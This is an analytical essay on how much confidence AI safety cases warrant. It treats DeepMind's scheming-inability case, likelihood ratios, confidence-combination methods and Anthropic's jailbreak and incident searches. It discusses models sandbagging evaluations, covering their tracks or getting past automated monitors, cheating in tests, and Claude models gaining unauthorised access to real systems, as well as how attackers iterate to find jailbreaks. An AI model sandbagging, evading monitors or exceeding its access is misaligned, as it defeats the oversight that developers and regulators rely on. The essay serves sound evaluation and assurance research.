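Two members of the team judged the likelihood ratio of the test results for each claim, using five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. A ratio above 1 corresponds to one of the confirmation grades, a ratio near 1 to a neutral result, and a ratio below 1 to disconfirmation. The reviewers did not set numerical boundaries between the grades.

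Suppose the claim is that a model lacks some ability, and the model has failed a test of that ability. Suppose also that a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time and a model with it would fail 50% of the time, perhaps because the test leaves out tools the model would have in deployment. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so a reader who began with a 50% credence in the claim should move to about 66%. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the credence rises to about 90%.

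### One set of results, two strengths of evidence

The main finding of the review is that the same results support a narrow claim about the tests better than a wide claim about deployment. The reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same pair of grades for situational awareness. An appendix grades the individual steps:

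| Claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model performs worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

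The gap arises because DeepMind mainly tested the language model, but a company deploys a larger system. The reviewers list eleven components of such a system, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the work. Some of these could make up for what the model lacks. For example, a prompt may contain facts about the deployment that the model could not have worked out itself, and software that chains many steps together may produce a harmful result from actions that each look innocent. A model that could reliably do the test tasks would seldom fail them, but a system that was dangerous in deployment could contain a model that does fail them, as in the example with the ratio of 1.9.

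The eleven situational-awareness tasks also provide weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would. The reviewers found that nine of them test the same thing, whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent tests would have a combined ratio of about 86 and raise a credence from 50% to 99%. Three would have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise it to 77%.

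The reviewers give the most weight to two of the stealth tasks, in which the model has to cover its tracks or get past an automated monitor. They give less weight to a long task that a model could fail through poor planning alone. The two tasks on which Gemini came close to human performance may measure persuasion or speed as much as stealth.

Deliberate failure, known as sandbagging, could weaken all of these results. A model with situational awareness might recognise a test of situational awareness and fail on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers object that it gave no argument for ruling it out. A capable model fails the good test, for example, only 10% of the time when it tries to pass. If there is a 40% chance that it would fail deliberately, its overall chance of failing is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%. The likelihood ratio then drops from 9.5 to about 2.1,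 making the good test almost as weak as the poor one.

The moderate grade for the narrow claim about situational awareness looks too low. The reviewers reason that poor tool use or a lack of persistence could also explain the failures. But a model that fails for those reasons still does not reliably do the tasks, so these explanations are compatible with the narrow claim and weaken only the inference from failing the tasks to lacking awareness. If Gemini could reliably do the tasks as the testers set them, 50 failures in a row on most of them would be very unlikely. "Strong confirmation" would have been a fairer grade, and it would have increased the gap between the narrow and wide claims.

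Narrow claims can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, two months before the review appeared, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three situational-awareness tasks that no earlier model could solve consistently. The model's results on the other tasks were inconsistent, and Google continued to class it as below the alert threshold. DeepMind had limited its 2025 case to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when the case would expire, because developers are working to increase situational awareness, which makes products more useful. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a "Tracked Capability Level", a threshold for risks that may begin below the severe scale.

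### Does the argument need both inabilities?

If DeepMind is right that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness, the absence of either is enough for safety. This helps its argument, because two weakly supported claims can give fairly good support to the conclusion that at least one of them is true. Suppose a reader has 66% credence that the model lacks stealth and 66% that it lacks situational awareness. If the two are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.34², or about 88%.

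The independence of the two claims is doubtful, however, because sandbagging would affect both sets of tests, as would testing the model without the tools it has in deployment. If the claims were always true or false together, the probability would stay at 66%. The reviewers would prefer DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. They argue that a stealthy model without awareness could learn what it needs from its prompt, and that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax oversight.

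The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. In response, the reviewers cite two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

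The strength of these examples depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind did not define the term in its safety case, so the reviewers set their own minimum, which is $1 billion for financial losses. Only CrowdStrike meets it. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and it could argue that neither accident qualifies. The CrowdStrike example still exposes a weakness in the premise. If an honest mistake can get past a company's controls and do that much damage, a saboteur might only need to make a change that looks like one.

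### What a grade leaves to the reader

A grade of confirmation, unlike a posterior probability, describes only the new evidence, so people who start from different credences can use the same grade. For example, two readers can agree that a likelihood ratio of 1.9 is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, even though it raises one reader's credence from 10% to about 17% and the other's from 90% to about 94%.

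This also means that weak confirmation of inability is not evidence that the model is dangerous. The reviewers state that their counter-cases are not meant to show that severe harm will occur.

In the abstract of its safety case, DeepMind called its models "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm by scheming. On the ODNI scale, that would mean at least 95%. A reader who started at 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95%, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' "weak confirmation". A reader who started at 90% would need a ratio of only about 2.1. DeepMind and its reviewers could therefore both be right, but only if there were already good reasons, apart from these tests, to think the model lacked the ability.

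Neither DeepMind nor the reviewers supply that starting credence. DeepMind did not assess how confident it was in each part of its argument. The reviewers recommend that developers do this, but did not attempt their own assessment because they thought it would have little value while so many defeaters remained. The person deciding about deployment has to supply the starting credence, probably from experience with earlier models and from other tests of this one. If that credence already rests partly on the results of these sixteen tasks, the same results cannot be used to raise it again.

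Two careful reviewers might choose different grades because the grades have no set boundaries. One could call a likelihood ratio of 3 "weak" and another could call it "moderate". The review gives one grade for each claim and doesn't show whether the two people who weighed the evidence initially disagreed. It also describes the two stealth tasks with human-like scores in different ways. One appendix calls them weak as evidence about stealth, while another says they provide weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Those descriptions imply likelihood ratios on different sides of 1, or close to it.

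The reviewers considered publishing numbers but decided against it because they thought the required probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tasks measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment.

But those disputes are largely about one number, the chance that a system capable of scheming in deployment would fail the tests. If one reviewer puts it at 50% and another at 20%, their likelihood ratios are 1.9 and 4.75, and a 50% credence that the system is incapable rises to 66% or 83%. Publishing both estimates would show readers what the reviewers disagree about and how much it matters, which a one-word grade cannot do. This would not require a probability for the whole safety case, although other researchers have calculated one for an argument about cyberattacks. The two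 people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

### Testing whether the decision maker understands

A grade is useful only when someone combines it with other knowledge, so it matters whether the decision-maker can do that. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a way to find out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), written by some of the same people as the April review. They worry that companies now produce safety documents under time pressure and with AI help, so a coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it.

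Under their method, an organisation first explains why its understanding is good enough for the decision. It must show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence and fits with outside knowledge, or explain where it does not. It must also identify its "felicitous falsehoods" and show that they are true enough for the purpose. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses this term for simplifications that are not strictly true. In DeepMind's case, one candidate would be the assumption that a model either can or cannot scheme, since the ability might be partial.

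The decision maker then prepares a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that their understanding is sufficient. They support this claim with evidence that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they do not understand and whether that matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, using DeepMind's safety case and the April review as material. They found that applying the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass would make better decisions. For DeepMind's case, one question could be what "weak confirmation" implies about the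 chance that Gemini can scheme. An executive who answered that the chance must be high would have mistaken a grade of the evidence for a probability.

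## Putting a number on a safety case: the cyber inability argument

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose not to publish probabilities, but a group from the same Arcadia Impact taskforce had already tried to calculate one for a different inability argument, that a model cannot give people dangerous help with cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a small part of that argument with inputs made up for illustration. One method gave a confidence of 17% and another gave zero. Neither figure is an estimate for a real model, but the exercise shows how much a developer would have to know before stating 95% confidence in a safety case.

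### The argument, node by node

The argument comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They draw it as a tree, dividing each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. Many steps also have a side-claim stating what must be true for the step to work, for example that the list of narrower claims is complete.

The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" numerically because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably, and that a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that was not achievable at the time.

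The next level separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can design a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument for novel attacks depends on the developer's ability to respond rather than on the model's inability. The developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

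The template then uses proxy tasks in place of the real attack. These are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and the other tests exploiting them. The model counts as not providing dangerous help if a non-expert using it performs below the level of the next tier of attacker, a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". The developer must show that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the pass mark separates the two tiers, ideally by measuring how people score without the model.

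The claims at the bottom of the argument are test results, such as a score below the apprentice's on the first set of exercises. These are almost certain once someone has checked the records. Most of the doubt is in the side-claims, including the claim that the testers elicited the model's full ability. That claim fails if the testers made too little effort or if the model was sandbagging.

Goemans and colleagues attach eight defeaters to the tree but treat every claim as either true or false. They suggest later work could give each claim a probability and carry these up to the top claim.

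### How doubt travels up an argument

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, the method that the DeepMind reviewers later used. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created it, assign probabilities last. The analyst first checks that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence is strong enough to treat each supported claim as true. Challengers then look for defeaters. While a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it applies to and every claim above it count as unsupported, whatever their probabilities. The system's developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the residual doubt as a negligible risk.

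Only then does the analyst estimate the probability of each bottom claim given its evidence. If a higher claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, and they are independent, the analyst multiplies:

confidence in the claim = confidence in the side-claim × confidence in subclaim 1 × confidence in subclaim 2 × …

If ten steps are independent and the analyst is 95% confident in each, the confidence that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the analyst doesn't know whether the steps are independent, adding the ten 5% doubts shows that the confidence is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two steps can fail together, and 95% if all ten always hold or fail together.

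Dependence therefore strengthens an argument in which every step must hold. But it weakens the combined support from separate lines of evidence for the same claim, such as those that relied on Claim 1 in Anthropic's misalignment argument.

### Seventeen per cent, or zero

Barrett and colleagues expanded the branch about novel attacks. They supposed that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, and assumed these probabilities:

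| Step | Claim, given its evidence | Side-claim about the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the AI offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay occurs between the steps | – | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the method that adds doubts gives a lower bound of zero.

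To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3%. With 100 inputs, each would have to be about 99.95%. One of the seven is a forecast that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. It is hard to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure of that before it happened.

The 17% is the probability that every premise is true, which is usually lower than the probability that the conclusion is true. For example, if revising the safety case took six days but detection and shutdown took a few hours each, one premise would be false, but the developer would still meet the seven-day limit. A slow response also does harm only if a serious attack occurs, so the 17% does not imply an 83% chance of a disaster.

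The figures are more useful for comparing improvements. One defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting it would raise the figure for detection from 60% to 85%, which raises the total from 17% to 25%. Another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting that would raise the figure for shutdown from 80% to 90%, and the total only to 20%. Because the total is a product, this ranking depends only on the two proportional increases, so even large errors in the other five inputs would change the total but not the ranking.

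### Fifty copies of a language model

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities that other people could reproduce, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because they had no human experts available. They gave the instances 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

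They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's users and better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then estimated the probability that each of the template's defeaters would prove justified. The table gives averages over ten runs.

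| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks the model will fail | 66% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Evaluators cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers have better training data than evaluators | 73% |
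| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of these problems in a finished safety case, so the figure applies to the template and not to any company's argument.

The estimates varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors, so their consistency is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The final average also gave more weight to instances that changed their answers least, whether or not those answers were well founded. Seven of the eight estimates are too close together to help a developer decide which problem to tackle first.

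The test on Metaculus questions offers limited reassurance about the panel's 68%. Those questions had dates and definite answers, while "combined scores miss real capabilities" has neither, so nobody can check whether the 68% was well calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated.

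Barrett and colleagues assumed the inputs behind the 17% instead of getting them from the panel. They concluded that a figure for the full safety case could easily fall to zero, and that a developer could not use it to decide when to stop working on safety. They still recommend the process because it makes people state their assumptions, look for defeaters and work out which ones matter. They think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a trusted number.

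### New rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both methods penalise thorough arguments, since every extra subclaim lowers the total. Their new method, published in December 2025, chooses the calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

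| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independently | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by conditional confidences of 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
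| One removes every concern that the others remove | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes concerns independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a 150-fold difference. The choice of relationship can therefore matter far more than an error of a few points in any input.

The last row covers cases such as both testing a program and analysing its code. If testing gives 95% confidence that the program lacks a certain fault and the analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the doubts are independent, their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

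The analyst then multiplies by their confidence in the side-claim, which here is that the two methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding good evidence has reduced confidence. This happens because the rule assigns zero confidence to the case where the side-claim fails, even though the developer would still have the test results. Including them gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is cautious, but its result is not always a reasonable credence.

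The new method still gives a low figure for the cyber example because of the assumed inputs. Revision depends on detection, and shutdown depends on both, so multiplication is still the right calculation if each input is conditional on the earlier steps. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8% instead of 17% only because they leave out the 80% for the side-claim about delays.

The analyst can ignore residual doubts after showing that their combined risk is negligible. For example, ten minor warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the probability that a doubt will have no effect and include that in the calculation. Barrett and colleagues found that both are difficult for novel cyberattacks, because the developer has to judge the likelihood and harm of attacks that nobody can yet describe.

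For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. In their example, an unreliable standard for judging test results lets a faulty program pass 33% of the time, while a correct program passes 98.5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3. Requiring an easily tested specification changes these figures to 13% and 99.5% and raises the ratio to about 7.5. The probabilities were "plucked from the air", but working through them revealed a weak point in the argument and a way to strengthen it.

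### The case against quantification

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can sharpen judgement or suppress it, and they cite two failures of decision-making. Different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather.

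In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined the evidence for quantification. They reviewed twelve techniques and found implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one. They changed the proposers' own examples as little as possible, to avoid the objection that they had misused a technique.

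In one case, a system had 21 hazards, with good evidence that engineers had dealt with 20 of them and very poor evidence about the other. The technique's score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still passed. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence were the same, but the score dropped to 0.08 and the argument failed.

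Another technique calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that the list of its hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. A third technique could give very high confidence in a list of hazards compiled by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questions were about whether information on the engineers' competence existed, not whether they were competent.

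Graydon and Holloway object to how little these techniques had been tested, not to probability theory itself. They found that proposers had mostly offered worked examples instead of tests, and that only two techniques had any empirical support. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other had a survey of 21 safety experts who gave their opinions of it after a presentation. They also found no trustworthy source for the input probabilities and, in most papers, no clear rule for what a decision maker should do with a result such as 80%.

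Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject most of these arguments at its logical check, before calculating anything, because nobody would accept as true a claim with 0.1% confidence or very poor evidence. This answers the extreme examples but not milder ones. Suppose 20 hazards each have 95% confidence, a 21st has 70%, and all carry equal weight. If the 70% claim passes the check, the average is 93.8%. An executive who saw only the average would miss the weak claim, though an analyst who looked at each claim would notice it. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general confidence level below which a claim fails the check.

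They have a better answer to the example in which the number of hazards changes the result. If the weights reflect each hazard's share of the risk, splitting one hazard into ten also splits its weight among the ten, so the average stays the same unless the evidence changes.

The testing that Graydon and Holloway called for has still not been done. They proposed checking whether different analysts, or different acceptable arguments for the same system, produce similar results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. They warned that agreement is not enough, since a technique that always gave "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. This also applies to agreement among the panel of language models. Bloomfield and Rushby tested their method against the counterexamples, but not against the record of real systems.

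Time is a further concern. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that assessing an argument with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours with their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief, 14 hours with a Bayesian network, and 26 hours with a method that uses Dempster–Shafer theory. They guessed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about combining claims takes 30 seconds.

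Five minutes seems far too short for a question such as whether a company would follow its shutdown procedure. At an hour for each of the 132 pieces of evidence in their model, Certus would take about 134 hours, which is still much less than the outside reviewers spent on DeepMind's safety case. The lack of trustworthy inputs is a more serious problem than the time required, which is reasonable for a decision about a frontier model.

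### Reporting ignorance separately

Some methods don't reduce everything to a single probability. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains one with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The method instead gives a star a "Belief" of 1/6, because one side definitely has a star, and a "Plausibility" of 4/6, because as many as four sides could. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if the observer saw them.

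These measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a reviewer assigns 30% to the claim that a model cannot help attackers, 10% to the claim that it can, and leaves 60% unassigned. Belief that it cannot is 30%, and Plausibility is 90%. Reporting only the midpoint, 60%, would hide how inconclusive the tests were. CSET suggests that policymakers ask, for any AI risk, how strong the evidence is that it will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

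A reviewer of an AI system has to choose the 30%, 10% and 60% by judgement, which is harder than counting the sides of a die. The range alone also does not settle a decision, because a cautious official might act on the lower figure and a developer on the higher one.

Combining several people's judgements can also go badly wrong. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability, and another is 99% sure that it failed deliberately. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a broken test. Dempster's original rule discards the conflicting combinations and so gives 100% confidence that the test was broken, which both reviewers thought very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules. Graydon and Holloway's example with 21 hazards used a technique from this family, so a total can still hide a weak claim even when ignorance is reported separately.

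Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related system called subjective logic. It describes a claim by belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, and the usual setting for a true-or-false claim, the three values are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

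Uncertainty is 100% with no evidence and about 2% with 50 pieces of evidence for the claim and 50 against. If the analyst starts from even odds, the probability of the claim is 50% in both cases, so the separate uncertainty value distinguishes a claim with no evidence from one with plenty of evidence on both sides.

"Compositional semantics" in the title means that each kind of link has a fixed rule, so confidence in the whole argument can be calculated from its parts. For each link, the analyst must judge how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how strongly if it is false. In ordinary probabilities, the conclusion might have a 95% chance of being true if the premise is true and a 30% chance if the premise is false. If the premise has a 60% chance of being true, the conclusion then has a 69% chance. This way, the analyst doesn't have to reject a conclusion whenever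 one premise fails. But the analyst has to justify two judgements for every link, each with its own uncertainty, when the lack of trustworthy inputs was already the main difficulty.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods suit Assurance 2.0 poorly, because they assess an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest a simpler display that shows decision makers the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of expert agreement and the calculated confidence side by side. The ratings for evidence quality and expert agreement resemble the IPCC's two grades.

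They also suggest putting the probability in the claim itself, for example "the probability of cyber misuse harm exceeding $X billion is no more than Z%". The developer would then have to argue that the risk does not exceed a stated level, instead of calculating afterwards how confident to be that it is "acceptable".

### What practitioners rely on

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025), Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 people who had worked on real safety cases how they gain confidence in them. The most common answers were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists. According to Barrett and colleagues, only one person viewed quantitative methods favourably, while 13 viewed them negatively and five had no clear opinion. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. Others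 doubted that one number could capture qualitative evidence or that the results would be trustworthy. The extra work was also a major barrier.

The interviews are evidence of what practitioners trust, which may differ from what works. Graydon and Holloway made the same objection to the survey of 21 experts, because the experts' approval of a technique did not show that it was accurate. Outside review has had at least some successes. Barrett and colleagues cite external reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system could launch a missile inadvertently. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

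## "We have not found": statements that report a search

A company that looks for a flaw and finds none can report this without giving a probability or claiming that the flaw is absent. Anthropic did so twice in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It first reported on its search for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, in this case those against cyberattacks: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." It also wrote about the model's own abilities: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities."

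Both sentences literally describe what Anthropic has seen. If an outsider had published a critical jailbreak the next day, the first sentence would still have been true when Anthropic wrote it. To learn anything about the model or its safeguards, a reader has to know how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed.

A count of the incidents a search found can be accurate and still fall short of the total. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that "we found three incidents" in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. The company noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth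 incident in the missed set.

### What Anthropic was looking for, and where

"Critical" is the top level of a draft scale that Anthropic published for jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards. The scale has five levels, starting at "informational", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily attackers could discover the technique. Anthropic could therefore have found a jailbreak rated "high", one level down, and still have written the same sentence.

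A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. Hard-to-find jailbreaks are therefore less likely to be rated critical, although Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion.

The scale also depends on what other tools can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have received a high rating then, but it would get the lowest today because every scanner detects the flaw. A company could therefore stop finding critical jailbreaks because public tools had improved, even without any improvement in its safeguards.

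In the summary where they appear, neither of the two sentences comes with a number of testers, their hours or the point at which they stopped. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has nearly identical sentences and describes the capability tests in detail. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its own card. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran four tests with the safeguards off:

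| Test | What the model starts from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 41 flaws, 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | Fully patched open-source software, with no clues | About 830 entry points |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier Claude model had found | 250 trials |
| ExploitGym | Known flaws in real software | 869 flaws |

Mythos 5.1 built a complete exploit, meaning working attack code, in 245 of the 250 Firefox trials and 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, so the statement about novel capabilities can't rest on the model failing at these tasks. Three of the four tests begin with a flaw that someone has already found, and ExploitBench's automatic checks establish whether an exploit works, not whether its technique is new. "No indication" is weaker evidence than the model failing a test would be, because it may only mean that nobody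 noticed anything new in tests that mostly measure something else.

The missing ability matters because it is part of Anthropic's definition of its higher tier of cyber risk. A model in that tier can carry out whole operations autonomously and develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but wrote that the model was getting closer to the higher one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the outside testers. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. All five assessed the model's effect on AI research, so they provide evidence about that but not about either of the cyber statements. METR was not checking whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

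### From a failed search to a credence

Let p be the credence that an ability exists before the search, and d the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search never gives a false alarm, Bayes' rule becomes

credence after a failed search = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% credence that the model has the ability, and the search has a probability d of finding the ability if it exists. If d is 80%, a failed search lowers the credence to about 5%. If d is 40%, it lowers the credence to about 13%. A reader who considers both values equally likely should use their average, 60%, which gives about 9%. To lower the credence to 1%, d would have to be about 96%.

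The prior for a jailbreak should probably be much higher than 20%, since a single working prompt among a vast number is enough. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". If a reader is 90% sure that a critical jailbreak exists, and a search with an 80% chance of finding it finds nothing, the reader should still be 64% sure. For safeguards, it is more useful to know how much effort the search took. "A team with this much skill and access found nothing in 500 hours" gives a reader some idea of how much effort an attacker would need, even if a jailbreak almost certainly exists.

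Testers can sometimes measure d. AISI built an automated monitor to find cases of models cheating in its tests. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples people had found by hand. AISI presents its counts as lower bounds. If such a monitor finds 30 cases and misses a quarter of all cases, the true number is about 40. The miss rate could be higher in practice, because the cases people find by hand may be easier to detect.

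Anthropic's second search for incidents, widened to about 481 million transcripts, provides a similar check. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests by the same outside partner with the same kind of misconfiguration, so finding them again is little evidence of whether the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

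### The rule of three

Testers who run many trials without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial independently has a chance r of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 6% limit on Gemini's success rate, after 50 unsuccessful attempts at a task, came from the same calculation. A limit of one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

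The rule requires independent trials. Suppose a model had failed all 410 ExploitBench runs. Applying the rule to the runs would give an upper limit of 0.7% on its success rate. But the runs are ten attempts at each of 41 flaws, and the model might fail all ten attempts at a flaw for the same reason. Counting flaws instead of runs raises the limit to about 7%.

Attackers violate a second assumption, that future attempts will resemble the tests. Suppose one style of prompt in a thousand always gets past a safeguard, and testers try 300 styles at random. They have a 74% chance of missing the one that works. If they miss it, they will correctly report that the failure rate is below 1%, since the true rate is 0.1%. But the rule only gives an upper limit on the average failure rate over the kinds of prompts that testers sampled. An attacker looks for the worst case and learns from each refusal,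 and one who finds the working style will succeed every time and can pass it on to others.

Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

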